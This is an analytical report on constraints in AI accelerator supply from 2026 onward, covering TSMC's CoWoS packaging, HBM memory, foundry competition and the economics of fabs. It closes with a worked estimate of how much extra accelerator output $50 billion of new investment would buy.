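When an analyst on TSMC's July 2026 call asked about competition from Intel's packaging, Wei said TSMC's packaging capacity was so tight that "it limits my customers' growth", and he welcomed the alternative. Packaging was still short in September, according to Chen. However, Chiam and colleagues had described the packaging shortage as easing, and the earlier comparison of inputs suggested that memory would run out before packaging. These accounts can all be true because customers differ, and a company with plenty of memory under contract can still be short of packaging. Wei's statement is good evidence that packaging was limiting some of TSMC's customers, since a supplier gains little by telling investors that it is holding back its customers' growth.

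#### Tool orders

Packaging tools take at least seven to nine months to arrive, according to *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026). The bonders that SK Hynix ordered for its memory stacks took about six months. These waits are short by the standards of a chip factory, but they matter because demand has grown so quickly. Suppose demand doubles every year and TSMC orders just enough tools to meet today's level. Nine months later, demand has risen by 68 per cent, and the enlarged lines can meet only 60 per cent of it. TSMC orders ahead of demand to avoid this, but its customers have kept raising their forecasts.

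TSMC was also slow to divide up its orders for 2027. At the start of 2026 it gave suppliers a much larger forecast of the tools it would need that year, according to DIGITIMES (2026), a Taiwanese trade paper. In July it still had not told them who would get the orders. The suppliers feared a price war and feared that they would not be able to deliver on time.

If capacity is due to rise steadily from 130,000 to 200,000 wafers a month during 2027, delaying the whole expansion by a month would lose about 70,000 wafers over the year, enough to package more than 800,000 Rubins. Money could shorten this delay, because TSMC could order earlier and accept higher prices. Extra money would help less on the building sites, where DIGITIMES reports that crews already work in shifts around the clock.

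#### Bigger packages

A larger package takes up more of each wafer and can also take more time on each machine. Rubin has ten main parts to place: two processor dies and eight memory stacks. If it also needs one bridge between the processors and one for each stack, that makes 19 placements. If the same machines place both the parts and the bridges, they would finish about half as many packages as they would without bridges.

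TSMC is shifting more of its capacity to CoWoS-L, the method that uses bridges. According to a broker's note relayed by the Chinese financial site CFi (2026), TSMC expects CoWoS-L to make up more than 50 per cent of its CoWoS capacity at the end of 2026 and 70 per cent in 2027. On the estimates above, CoWoS-L capacity would grow from about 65,000 wafers a month to 140,000, while capacity for the other CoWoS methods would shrink slightly.

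Su reports that TrendForce expected Nvidia's shipments of high-end GPUs to rise by only about 30 per cent in 2026. CoWoS capacity rose by an estimated 86 per cent that year. Memory shortages and other customers' orders explain some of the difference, and so does Rubin's larger interposer. If most customers moved to the 9.5-reticle design planned for 2027, 260,000 wafers a month would hold fewer packages than 130,000 wafers of Rubins, although each package would provide far more computing power.

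#### Testing

In July Wei said testing machines were in short supply because some customers' products needed far more testing than before, and that TSMC had to spend more on the machines. The number of machines a factory needs is proportional to how long each package takes to test. To illustrate with invented test times, a factory testing 1.5 million packages a month at 90 per cent uptime needs about 380 machines if each package takes ten minutes, and 760 if it takes twenty. A more complicated chip that takes longer to test can therefore cause a shortage of machines even if the number of packages stays the same.

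#### Losses

As in memory stacks, losses compound with each part added. If each placement succeeds 99.8 per cent of the time, a package with ten parts has a yield of 98 per cent, and one with 20 parts has a yield of 96 per cent.

TSMC's packaging yields are already above 98 per cent, so improving them would add little output. At a 98 per cent yield, starting 1.56 million Rubins a month would still destroy about 62,000 processor dies and 250,000 memory stacks each month.

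Losses matter more when a customer moves to a less experienced packaging company. Suppose memory limits output and Nvidia sends a fifth of its packages to a line with a yield of 90 per cent instead of 98. Nvidia would have more packaging capacity, but it would waste more memory stacks, and its total output would fall by about 1.6 per cent. Extra packaging capacity with poor yields helps only if packaging is scarcer than the parts that go into it.

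#### Substrates and glass cloth

The substrate under each CoWoS unit consists of layers of copper wiring and insulating film on a stiff core. The most common film is ABF, made by the Japanese company Ajinomoto. Glass cloth inside the core keeps it from expanding and warping. Nittobo, also Japanese, makes most of the low-expansion cloth that large packages need, and the trade press began reporting shortages of it in 2025.

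Larger packages use more of both materials. Fewer substrates also fit on each manufacturing panel, so a single fault wastes more material. On TSMC's October 2026 call, an analyst listed ABF among the possible limits on AI chips, according to Wallstreetcn's transcript. Nvidia's agreements with Kinsus and Samsung Electro-Mechanics suggest that it takes the risk seriously. If substrates run short, a new CoWoS line won't increase the supply of accelerators, because the extra units will have to wait for substrates.

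### The reported price rise

In October 2026 TSMC was considering raising CoWoS prices by as much as 20 per cent, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*, which cites TrendForce and unnamed supply-chain sources. TSMC had not confirmed the plan. Its Taiwanese rival ASE had already announced price increases on advanced packaging, with the largest at 20 per cent or more, according to CFi.

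Such a rise would hardly reduce demand. If a packaging wafer cost $12,000 and held 12 Rubin accelerators, a 20 per cent increase would add $200 to the cost of each, or 0.4 per cent of a $50,000 price.

It is also poor evidence of how supply responds to price. Dividing the 54 per cent minimum growth expected in 2027 by a 20 per cent price rise gives an elasticity of 2.7. But TSMC had told toolmakers about its larger plans for 2027 at the start of 2026, months before anyone reported the price rise, so most of that growth belongs in the baseline.

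### Outside packaging companies

In December 2025, three companies besides TSMC were speeding up their expansion of CoWoS-type capacity, according to Chen and Chen, in *TSMC expands CoWoS capacity with Nvidia booking over half for 2026-27*: ASE and Amkor, which package chips for many customers, and UMC, a Taiwanese contract chipmaker that makes silicon interposers. The same article reports that Nvidia had reserved more than half of TSMC's CoWoS capacity for 2026 and 2027, which gave other customers a strong reason to look elsewhere.

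These companies are the only alternative already adding substantial volume. Zeng names TSMC's shortfall as the main source of ASE's growth in 2026. TSMC can most easily hand over the "on substrate" half of the work, which resembles the packaging that ASE and Amkor have done for years. But that increases output only if TSMC can make more interposer units to send them. A company that does both halves adds more output but has more to learn.

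The best available guide to the volume of high-end cloud accelerators is a November forecast by DIGITIMES (2026). DIGITIMES expects 26 million in 2027, with TSMC packaging 85.8 per cent of them, or 22.3 million. That is close to the 23.3 million that TSMC's estimated capacity would allow, assuming an average of 165,000 wafers a month during 2027, 12 packages per wafer and 98 per cent yield.

That leaves 3.7 million accelerators for everyone else, including Intel. At Rubin's size, these accelerators would need about 26,000 packaging wafers a month, roughly half of the 50,000 to 60,000 that TrendForce estimates outside companies could provide. Some of that capacity may be for other kinds of chips or may cover only half of the process. None of these companies appears to publish its yield on large accelerators, so the higher capacity figure is a poor basis for a forecast.

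### Intel's EMIB

Intel's EMIB, short for embedded multi-die interconnect bridge, replaces the interposer with small silicon bridges set into the substrate. The processor dies and memory stacks sit directly on top. This design saves the cost of a large interposer, but signals that do not cross a bridge must use the substrate's coarser wiring, which limits performance. A newer version, EMIB-T, adds vertical connections through the bridges to shorten the path for signals.

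Intel has sold products with EMIB since 2017, so the basic method is proven in volume. It is much less proven for very large accelerators designed by other companies. TrendForce expects Google to adopt EMIB-T in 2027 and says Amazon is testing EMIB, according to Su. TrendForce also expects CoWoS-L to remain the main method until 2028, because it is more mature and has better yields. Intel does not publish volumes or yields for these customers.

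EMIB avoids TSMC's interposer lines but needs a large, complicated substrate, so it could worsen the shortage of substrates and glass cloth. Customers also have to redesign their packages to use EMIB. Because Google started early, it could get some EMIB packages in 2027, as part of the 3.7 million accelerators that DIGITIMES attributes to companies other than TSMC. A customer that starts a new design in December 2026 is unlikely to get many packages before 2028.

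### Packaging on panels

TSMC is developing CoPoS ("chip on panel on substrate"), which replaces the round wafer with a square panel to waste less space around the edges. Press reports put the first panels at 310 mm across. The table shows how many interposers fit in a regular grid if a 3 mm rim is left unused.

| Interposer | Per 300 mm wafer | Per 310 mm panel |
|---|---|---|
| 4 reticles (Rubin) | 12 | 25 |
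| 9.5 reticles | 5 | 9 |
| 14 reticles | 2 | 4 |

The panel has only 36 per cent more area than the wafer but holds about twice as many packages. However, panels warp more easily and most existing machines handle round wafers, so TSMC needs new tools and a new process.

Chen and Chen reported in *TSMC's CoPoS equipment set for mid-2026; overseas suppliers shake up Taiwan firms* that the first of those tools were due in mid-2026. In July Wei told investors that a cheaper alternative to CoWoS needed about another year before customers could use it in production. He was probably describing the CoPoS pilot line, which would make mid-2027 the earliest date for small volumes. A new process then needs full production lines, customer approval and time to raise yields, so large volumes before late 2028 are unlikely, and 2029 is a safer assumption.

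A forecast reported by TechNews (2026) also suggests a slow start for panel-level and glass-substrate packaging. It puts the whole market at up to $8.1 billion in 2030, less than a fifth of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

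## Why the few suppliers expand cautiously and whether others can fill the gap

Construction times and machine deliveries set the earliest date for new capacity. Whether anyone starts building in time depends on the managers of TSMC, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron.

### Market shares

TSMC took a record 72.5 per cent of the world's contract chipmaking revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce figures in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). That revenue includes simple chips that many companies can make. *Three Misconceptions About the $402B Semiconductor Foundry Industry* (Cambou, 2026) cites a common estimate that puts TSMC's share of advanced chips at more than 90 per cent, and argues that loose definitions of "advanced" make TSMC's lead look smaller than it is.

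The other foundry shares in the table come from Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026). The HBM shares come from EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix's HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026), and the shares for all DRAM come from Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026). The packaging share is the DIGITIMES forecast for 2027.

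| Market | Largest supplier | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Contract chipmaking, Q2 2026 | TSMC 72.5% | Samsung 5.9%, SMIC 5.4% |
| HBM, Q2 2026 | SK Hynix 50% | Samsung 33%, Micron 18% |
| All DRAM, Q3 2026 | Samsung 37.8% | SK Hynix 28.7%, Micron 20.6% |
| Packaging of high-end cloud accelerators, 2027 | TSMC 85.8% | All others 14.2% |

TSMC's share of packaging capacity may be lower than its share of accelerators. In mid-2025 DIGITIMES expected 28 per cent of packaging capacity in 2026 to be "CoWoS-like", which presumably means lines outside TSMC.

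Shares of the HBM market can change quickly. Samsung's rose from 21 to 33 per cent in one quarter, while SK Hynix's fell from 58 to 50. The investment firm Bernstein estimates that Samsung moved ahead in the third quarter, with HBM revenue of $8.7 billion against SK Hynix's $7.6 billion (Kwon Seo-ah, iNews24, 2026). Bernstein worked from regional export statistics, so the figures are rough. Rival makers can replace each other like this because HBM, unlike processor designs, follows a common standard, and Nvidia can use stacks from any maker it has approved.

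If Bernstein is right, HBM made up only about 12 per cent of Samsung's DRAM revenue that quarter and 14 per cent of SK Hynix's. The two companies' decisions about new fabs therefore depend mostly on the outlook for ordinary memory.

### Cash is not the limit

TSMC held $126 billion in cash and securities at the end of September 2026, about twice its planned capital spending for the year. Its operations generated NT$920 billion in the third quarter, and it spent NT$443 billion of that on buildings and equipment, according to Wallstreetcn's transcript of its October call.

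Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) reports that on that call TSMC raised its forecast of 2026 sales growth from slightly above 40 per cent to 44 per cent but left its capital budget unchanged. The unchanged budget is weak evidence of caution, because with eleven weeks of the year left TSMC could have bought little more before January. Its growing cash pile is better evidence that it could afford to build more.

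SK Hynix made an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won in the third quarter, or 80 per cent of its revenue. It plans to spend at least 40 trillion won on capacity in 2026, so three months of profit would pay for about two years of investment at that rate. Ganglani reports that the company will return 100 trillion won to shareholders, although much of that comes from one-off gains on its stake in Kioxia, a Japanese maker of flash memory.

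Both companies are expanding quickly by their past standards. TSMC plans 13 factories in Taiwan over the next few years and five or six abroad. But neither needs a buyer's money to build faster, so an unconditional cash gift would probably add few chips.

### Why a rich company might hold back

A fab lasts much longer than most booms. Suppose a memory maker commits $20 billion to a South Korean fab in December 2026 and it opens in October 2029, in line with recent construction times. The fab then runs for ten years, earning $5 billion a year during the shortage and an average of $1.5 billion a year afterwards, before subtracting its cost.

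| End of shortage | Years of shortage prices | Earnings over ten years | Result after the $20 billion cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2028 | 0 | $15.0 billion | −$5.0 billion |
| December 2030 | 1.25 | $19.4 billion | −$0.6 billion |
| December 2032 | 3.25 | $26.4 billion | +$6.4 billion |

On these invented figures, which leave out interest, the fab loses money even if the shortage lasts through 2030. A fab that opened at the end of 2026 would get four years of shortage prices instead of 15 months. A fab started three years ago would therefore benefit much more from the shortage than one started now.

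Idle fabs are expensive because their machines lose value whether or not they run. According to EmbeddedRelated, a company that doesn't expand can lose market share, but if every company expands, the result is a glut.

Memory makers have been through many booms and busts. SK Hynix's operating profit fell from 20.8 trillion won in 2018 to 2.7 trillion in 2019, after the 2017–18 boom ended. It lost 1.8 trillion won in the third quarter of 2023 and made 7 trillion in the same quarter a year later, according to the South China Morning Post's *Nvidia supplier SK Hynix posts record profit*. Germany's Qimonda filed for insolvency in 2009 and Japan's Elpida in 2012. Irwin and Klenow's data covered 32 DRAM makers, but three companies now take 87 per cent of DRAM revenue.

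Cautious expansion can also leave suppliers short of capacity when demand rises. Samsung's P5 fab would probably have opened in 2026, in the middle of the shortage, if the company had not paused work on it during the last downturn.

#### Orders that exceed demand

Rationing gives customers a reason to order more than they need. Suppose TSMC can make 100 wafers and its customers need 140. If each customer expects to receive five-sevenths of its order, it can order 40 per cent more than it needs and hope to get the right amount. If they all do this, TSMC receives orders for 196 wafers. If it builds enough capacity to fill them all, it will have 40 per cent more than its customers need.

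Customers' forecasts can also add up to more than the market needs, even when each is honest. If five AI companies each expect to win 30 per cent of a market and order chips to match, together they order enough for 150 per cent of it. Wei described something similar on TSMC's July 2026 call, saying he believed every customer was telling the truth, but "you put all the truth together, it's not a truth". He attributed the excess to ambition, saying chief executives have to be aggressive.

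TSMC therefore checks whether customers have somewhere to put the chips. In July Wei said the company was looking at the location, construction and racks of AI data centres to make sure its chips would not sit in storage. By October it had sent teams to inspect building progress and power supply at American sites, and reported that the cloud companies were well prepared.

These visits can catch a customer who is hoarding chips in 2026. They help less in deciding whether to build a fab that opens in 2029, because many of the data centres that would use its chips do not exist yet. An inspector also cannot tell whether a finished data centre will earn enough to justify the next one.

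### Does scarcity suit the suppliers?

Large suppliers may also expand slowly to protect their prices, because extra output can lower the price of everything they sell. Suppose the price of HBM has to fall by 2 per cent for buyers to take 1 per cent more. If a maker with half the market raises its output by 10 per cent, total supply grows by 5 per cent and the price falls by 10 per cent. The maker's revenue falls by 1 per cent, even though it has paid for a new fab. A maker with 5 per cent of the market could make the same 10 per cent increase and gain almost 9 per cent in revenue.

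This explanation fits the memory makers better than TSMC, because they have let their prices rise sharply. SK Hynix's average DRAM price rose by about 30 per cent in the second quarter and by almost as much in the third, according to The Investor's *Chipmaker secures five-year supply deals as HBM demand drives capacity expansion* (2026). The combined increase was about two-thirds.

TSMC told customers to expect price increases of 5 to 10 per cent in 2026 on its most advanced processes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Why TSMC grew four times faster than its foundry rivals in 2025* (2026). Wei said in July that he would like to charge four or five times as much but that customers could not survive it. He also joked that he was jealous of the memory makers' 86 per cent gross margin, compared with TSMC's 66.4 per cent in the third quarter.

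Nvidia could survive a fivefold increase in wafer prices. At an assumed $20,000 a wafer and 19 Rubins per wafer, the processor silicon in each accelerator costs about $1,050, so the increase would add $4,200, or 8 per cent of the price of a $50,000 accelerator. For a small phone processor, the same increase might raise the cost of the silicon from $40 to $200, which would hurt a phone maker much more. TSMC could charge AI customers more than phone makers, so its restraint towards Nvidia looks like a choice. Wei explains that customers need to trust TSMC and make money themselves.

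TSMC charges less than AI customers would pay, so it has to ration its wafers. Wei said the company was working with customers to balance the supply of different kinds of processor. This pricing weakens the argument that TSMC benefits from scarcity, because TSMC can sell every extra wafer at the current price while customers are waiting. It also means that when a cloud company pays more for accelerators, Nvidia may keep much of the extra money instead of passing it on to TSMC, which decides whether to build a fab.

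Prolonged scarcity is a risk for TSMC too, because it encourages customers to help its rivals. TSMC's 3 nm lines were full through 2026 and 2027, and some large customers were considering Samsung and Intel, according to TechInsights' *Utilization in High-Value Nodes Spikes* (2026). In October Wei said TSMC did not want to leave business to others. But its restraint on prices may not last. In *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand*, Chen (2026) reports that supply-chain sources heard TSMC assert its bargaining power more openly on the October call.

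How suppliers respond to guarantees from buyers can help distinguish the two explanations. A supplier that fears empty fabs should build more if customers promise to pay during a slump, while one that profits from scarcity has less reason to. SK Hynix signed such agreements in 2026 and brought several projects forward, which suggests that it had held back for fear of empty fabs. But prices also soared that year and could have had the same effect. Both motives probably matter for the memory makers.

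### A shortage until 2030 or a glut by 2028

SK Hynix expects demand for memory to exceed supply through 2030. As recently as October 2025, it expected HBM to stay tight only through 2027, according to Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix* (2025). DIGITIMES also underestimated demand in mid-2025, when it considered a shortage of CoWoS-type packaging in 2026 relatively unlikely. Like SK Hynix, Wei expects demand to stay very strong until 2029 or 2030, but he is not sure whether it will dip before then.

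A glut is also possible by 2028 if AI companies cut their spending, because many of the fabs that companies approved during the boom will open in 2027 and 2028. *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) lists future overcapacity among the risks of the current boom. Investors seem worried, since SK Hynix's shares fell by just over half between their mid-year peak and late October. The Bank of Korea estimated that South Korean exports could be as much as $100 billion lower than forecast if American technology companies spend less on infrastructure.

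How fast demand must grow to sustain the shortage depends on how large the shortage is now. On the July call, an analyst said listeners assumed that demand for TSMC's 3 nm and newer chips was 30 to 50 per cent above supply. Wei would say only that the gap was "very big". The table compares a 40 per cent gap with a 10 per cent gap, assuming capacity grows by 30 per cent a year. The true gap might be 10 per cent if customers have inflated their orders.

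| Demand above supply now | Annual demand growth needed for a shortage at the end of 2028 | At the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10% | 20% |
| 10% | 24% | 27% |

A modest difference in assumed demand growth can therefore change a forecast from a shortage in 2030 to a glut in 2028. TSMC's revenue from AI and other high-performance chips grew by 71 per cent in the first three quarters of 2026, so a shortage at the end of 2028 looks more likely than a glut. Nobody has good evidence about 2030, but a manager who approves a fab today must bet on demand after 2029.

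### Which money changes a maker's plans

A promise to buy the output of a supplier's next fab protects the supplier from a slump after the fab opens. A higher price for this year's chips gives it more money but not that protection. The table compares three offers for the $20 billion fab described earlier. Two guarantee that the fab will earn at least $4 billion a year, one for its first five years and the other under a five-year contract that starts in December 2026. The third is a government subsidy for 35 per cent of the fab's cost.

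| Offer to the maker | Shortage ends in 2028 | Ends in 2030 | Ends in 2032 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −$5.0 billion | −$0.6 billion | +$6.4 billion |
| Guarantee for the first five years of output | +$7.5 billion | +$8.8 billion | +$10.8 billion |
| Guarantee from December 2026 to December 2031 | +$0.6 billion | +$1.9 billion | +$6.4 billion |
| Subsidy of 35% | +$2.0 billion | +$6.4 billion | +$13.4 billion |

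A guarantee's start date matters a great deal. A five-year contract signed now covers only the first 27 months of a fab that opens in October 2029, so it barely makes the project worthwhile.

The subsidy costs the government $7 billion whatever happens. The guarantee for the first five years costs the buyer $12.5 billion above the market price if the shortage ends in 2028, but nothing if the shortage lasts until late 2034. The guarantee is also worth less if the buyer might go bankrupt, because an AI company that promises to buy memory in 2030 is most likely to break its promise in the same slump that leaves the fab idle.

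Subsidies help most where building costs are high, and they can persuade a company to build in one country rather than another. If a subsidy only moves a planned fab from South Korea or Taiwan to the United States, it adds nothing to world supply, and the fab may open later.

Prepayment helps rich and poor suppliers in different ways. If a customer lends SK Hynix $5 billion for three years without interest, SK Hynix saves about $1.7 billion at a 10 per cent cost of capital. But SK Hynix doesn't need the cash, so a deposit that the customer loses by cancelling is more useful, because it shows that the customer is serious about the order. A company that is short of money, such as Intel's contract chipmaking business, may be able to build a fab only if it gets the cash.

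#### SK Hynix's agreements

By October 2026 SK Hynix had signed long-term agreements with 14 major customers, including the large cloud companies, according to Evertiq. They cover more than half of its production capacity for 2027 and 2028. Most run for five years, and the price follows the market within a range agreed with each customer. Money Today's *SK Hynix Secures Demand Visibility Through Five-Year Long-Term Supply Contract* (2026) reports that the agreements also include purchase commitments and deposits.

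SK Hynix's strategy chief, Song Hyun-jong, said in July that the company was basing its expansion on these agreements and would adjust it as customers confirmed their demand. He said this made it unlikely that the expansion would lead directly to oversupply. The agreements probably make SK Hynix more willing to build. But nearly all of its 2027 and 2028 output will come from fabs it had already started or planned, so for those years the agreements mostly determine who gets the memory.

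Price ceilings in such contracts also change how the market responds to extra money. TrendForce says ceilings cover nearly half of the DRAM sold under contract, and expects contract prices for ordinary DRAM to rise by 10 to 15 per cent in the fourth quarter. If the covered half has already reached its ceiling, prices for the other half would have to rise by roughly 20 to 30 per cent to produce that average. Customers without long-term agreements would then pay most of the increase.

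### Moving a design to another foundry

A customer who cannot get enough wafers from TSMC can't simply send its design to Samsung, because each foundry has its own rules for minimum wire width and spacing and its own library of small standard circuits. Engineers have to lay out the chip again with the new library. They also need versions of specialised blocks, such as the circuits that connect the chip to HBM, that have been tested on the new process. The foundry then makes new masks and test chips, and the customer checks the finished chips before ordering in volume.

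Wei said in July that choosing a new foundry, learning its technology, preparing capacity and ramping up takes about five years. In January he had estimated three to five years, with two to three for the design and one to two for the ramp. By the January figures, an accelerator design started on a Samsung or Intel process in December 2026 would reach volume production between December 2028 and December 2029, and full volume by the end of 2031 at the latest.

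Wei has an interest in making a switch sound difficult. A customer can shorten the delay by designing for two foundries. In 2020 Nvidia sold data-centre chips made by TSMC and gaming chips made by Samsung, both from the same generation of designs. But the customer has to pay for two design teams and must start before it knows how bad the shortage will be.

Developing a new process takes longer than adopting an existing one. If it takes five to seven years, as TSMC says, a new company that began in December 2026 would reach high-volume production between the end of 2031 and the end of 2033.

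### Can other companies fill the gap?

#### Samsung and Intel

Samsung has the money to compete with TSMC, and its foundry has won significant new orders this year (Farooqui, 2026, *Despite uptick, Samsung foundry revenue remained far behind TSMC in Q2 2026*). Yet its foundry revenue grew by only 1.8 per cent in the second quarter, to $3.26 billion (Su, 2026, Newtalk). That growth came partly from base dies for HBM and partly from higher prices. TSMC's revenue grew by $6.5 billion between the second and third quarters, about twice Samsung's total foundry revenue for the second quarter.

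Samsung and Intel both began selling 2 nm-class chips in the first quarter of 2026, before TSMC, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). Still, neither has won much of the accelerator business. Tom's Hardware describes Samsung's yields below 5 nm as too low for large orders, and expects Intel's 18A process to reach normal industry yields only in 2027. Intel's foundry was still deeply unprofitable at the end of 2025.

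Either company could supply a useful number of accelerators by 2029 or 2030 if customers start designs now. Intel can help sooner with packaging. In August, some orders were already moving from TSMC to Intel's plants in Malaysia, according to TrendForce's *Intel EMIB-T Push Gains Momentum as TSMC CoWoS Crunch Drives Spillover* (2026). Those packages still need processor dies, which mostly come from TSMC.

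#### Rapidus and Terafab

Japan's government and a group of Japanese companies set up Rapidus in 2022. If it meets its goal of mass production in 2027, it will have taken about five years, the short end of TSMC's range, with the help of a large subsidy and 2 nm technology licensed from IBM. Its early yields on dies as large as Rubin's would probably be poor, so it is unlikely to relieve the accelerator shortage much before 2029.

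Elon Musk's Terafab would be a bigger addition if it is ever built. *TSMC to Elon Musk* (Nenni, 2026) reports that when investors asked about it in April 2026, TSMC replied that there were no shortcuts. By October, TSMC was in talks about running the factory.

Such a deal would address each side's main problem. Musk would get engineers who know how to run an advanced process. TSMC would get a fab while risking less of its own money, if Musk agreed to bear the losses when the fab was idle. The fab would still have to wait in the same queue as every other new fab for lithography machines, and it would need experienced staff whom TSMC might have to take from other projects. If the project starts without a site or permits and takes as long as other American fabs, its first volume output would come in the first half of 2031.

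#### CXMT

CXMT is China's largest DRAM maker. The three leading makers and the Taiwanese companies in TrendForce's figures took about 90 per cent of DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and CXMT presumably had most of the rest. CXMT was aiming to mass-produce DDR5 server modules by the end of the year, according to a DIGITIMES headline in October.

CXMT does not make the HBM4 in Rubin, but it could increase HBM supply indirectly. If it sells ordinary memory to customers who would otherwise have bought from SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron, those companies can switch some of their lines to HBM. If a gigabyte of HBM takes as much wafer area as three gigabytes of ordinary memory, about seven 128-gigabyte server modules from CXMT would free enough area to make the HBM for one Rubin. CXMT's added supply would also lower the price of ordinary memory, which would make HBM relatively more profitable.

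American cloud companies may avoid CXMT for political reasons, but if Chinese companies buy its modules, they will leave more of the other makers' memory for everyone else. CXMT's growth is harder to speed up because export controls prevent it from buying EUV machines and restrict its access to other advanced equipment.

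## A worked estimate of what extra money buys, tested on 2023 to 2026

Suppose investors commit $50 billion to new chip factories on 1 January 2027, on top of what manufacturers already plan. They divide it among 3 nm logic, HBM and CoWoS packaging in the proportions that Rubin accelerators need. On central assumptions, the money produces no extra accelerators before mid-2029. By 2031 it adds about 3.3 million a year, or 5 per cent of the baseline.

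### What capacity costs

Published cost estimates for logic fabs vary by a factor of almost three. Bank of America estimated that Terafab would need more than $60 billion to reach 100,000 wafers a month, according to AllMind AI's *Musk's Terafab plans seen having limited impact on TSMC*. That is more than $0.6 billion per 1,000 wafers a month. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's Terafab semiconductor project could cost $5 trillion, Bernstein claims* gives $25–35 billion for a 2 nm fab that starts about 20,000 wafers a month, or $1.25–1.75 billion per 1,000. TSMC says 2 nm capacity costs substantially more than 3 nm capacity, so $1 billion per 1,000 is a reasonable central figure for 3 nm.

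Memory fabs cost less per wafer of capacity. The investment firm Bernstein assumed $35 billion for any modern fab, which Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing Elon Musk's Terafab* says may be too high for DRAM. Even at that price, a DRAM fab costs $0.18–0.35 billion per 1,000 wafers of monthly capacity, because it typically starts 100,000 to 200,000 wafers a month. The central case uses $0.25 billion, plus an assumed $0.1 billion for stacking. SK Hynix's P&T7 stacking plant will cost about $13 billion, according to *SK Hynix to invest in new advanced packaging plant* (NewMaxx, 2026). The stacking assumption would be right if that plant could handle 130,000 wafers a month.

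TSMC does not publish the cost of CoWoS capacity, but its budget gives an upper limit. Packaging, testing, mask making and other items take 10 to 20 per cent of the 2026 budget of $60–64 billion, or $6–13 billion. CoWoS capacity grew by an estimated 60,000 wafers a month that year, so each extra 1,000 wafers a month cost at most $0.1–0.2 billion. The central case uses $0.1 billion.

Dividing the wafer counts for one million Rubins by 12 gives the monthly capacity needed to make a million a year. The $0.6 billion for base dies is an assumption, since they use older processes.

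| Input | Wafers a month for 1 million Rubins a year | Cost per 1,000 | Total cost | Share of the $50 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 nm logic | 4,300 | $1.0 billion | $4.3 billion | $15 billion |
| DRAM for HBM, with stacking | 26,000 | $0.35 billion | $9.1 billion | $30 billion |
| HBM base dies | 1,300 | $0.6 billion | $0.8 billion | $3 billion |
| CoWoS | 7,100 | $0.1 billion | $0.7 billion | $2 billion |
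| Total | | | $14.9 billion | $50 billion |

The $50 billion therefore buys capacity for about 3.3 million accelerators a year. Memory takes most of the money, and packaging takes very little.

### When the capacity starts work

In the central case, TSMC builds on a prepared site in Taiwan and gets its EUV machines from ASML's 2028 schedule. The earlier estimate for such a fab put its first volume output between October 2028 and December 2029, with a midpoint in mid-May 2029. Packaging and testing take another six weeks, so the first extra accelerators appear in July 2029. Output then climbs steadily for 18 months.

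A new memory fab on a prepared South Korean site would produce its first wafers around October 2029, and accelerators containing its memory would follow from about January 2030. New packaging lines could be running by January 2028. If both take a year to reach full output, the three inputs could support these numbers of extra accelerators:

| Millions of accelerators | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | 2031 |
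|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| HBM from new fabs | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.7 | 3.3 |
| Packaging | 0 | 1.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Smallest of the three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.7 | 3.3 |

Memory would limit the total in 2029 and 2030 unless memory makers converted some ordinary DRAM lines. They would need to convert capacity of at most about 29,000 wafers a month, and could switch those lines back once the new fab was full. The central estimate assumes they do this, so logic limits the total instead. Phone and PC makers would get less memory in the meantime.

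The packaging lines would have nothing to package for a year and a half, so an investor could spend that $2 billion in 2028 instead without losing anything.

Lithography is a bigger problem. At the machine speeds and exposure counts used earlier, the new logic capacity needs about six EUV machines and the new memory capacity about nine. ASML was considering only about a dozen extra machines in 2028 for all its customers. Some of the 15 would therefore have to wait until 2029 or come from other chipmakers' orders, which would reduce output elsewhere.

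### Slow, central and fast cases

The slow case assumes that costs are high and ASML's 2028 schedule is already full. The fast case assumes low costs and an early place in that schedule.

| Assumption | Slow | Central | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per 1,000 wafers a month, 3 nm | $1.5 billion | $1.0 billion | $0.7 billion |
| Cost per 1,000, DRAM with stacking | $0.5 billion | $0.35 billion | $0.25 billion |
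| Cost per 1,000, CoWoS | $0.2 billion | $0.1 billion | $0.07 billion |
| Accelerators a year at full output | 2.3 million | 3.3 million | 4.6 million |
| First extra accelerators | July 2030 | July 2029 | January 2029 |
| Ramp | 24 months | 18 months | 12 months |

The baseline starts from the DIGITIMES forecast of 26 million high-end accelerators in 2027 and grows by an assumed 25 per cent a year. It treats every accelerator as the size of a Rubin, which is roughly consistent with the HBM supply TrendForce expects in 2027.

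| Year | Baseline | Slow | Central | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 26.0 million | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2028 | 32.5 million | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2029 | 40.6 million | 0 | 0.3 million (0.7%) | 2.3 million (5.7%) |
| 2030 | 50.8 million | 0.1 million (0.3%) | 2.2 million (4.4%) | 4.6 million (9.1%) |
| 2031 | 63.5 million | 1.2 million (1.8%) | 3.3 million (5.3%) | 4.6 million (7.3%) |

The fast case is close to an upper limit because memory makers would have to convert about 120,000 wafers a month of ordinary DRAM capacity by the end of 2029, equal to almost a third of the HBM wafers they process now. If the baseline grows by 40 per cent a year instead of 25, the central gain in 2031 falls from 5.3 to 3.3 per cent.

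In the central case, the money produces 5.9 million extra accelerators by the end of 2031. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Better value | Extra accelerators by end of 2031 | Worse value | Extra accelerators by end of 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First extra accelerators | January 2029 | 7.5 million | July 2030 | 2.5 million |
| 3 nm wafers per million accelerators | 37,000 | 6.4 million | 156,000 | 3.7 million |
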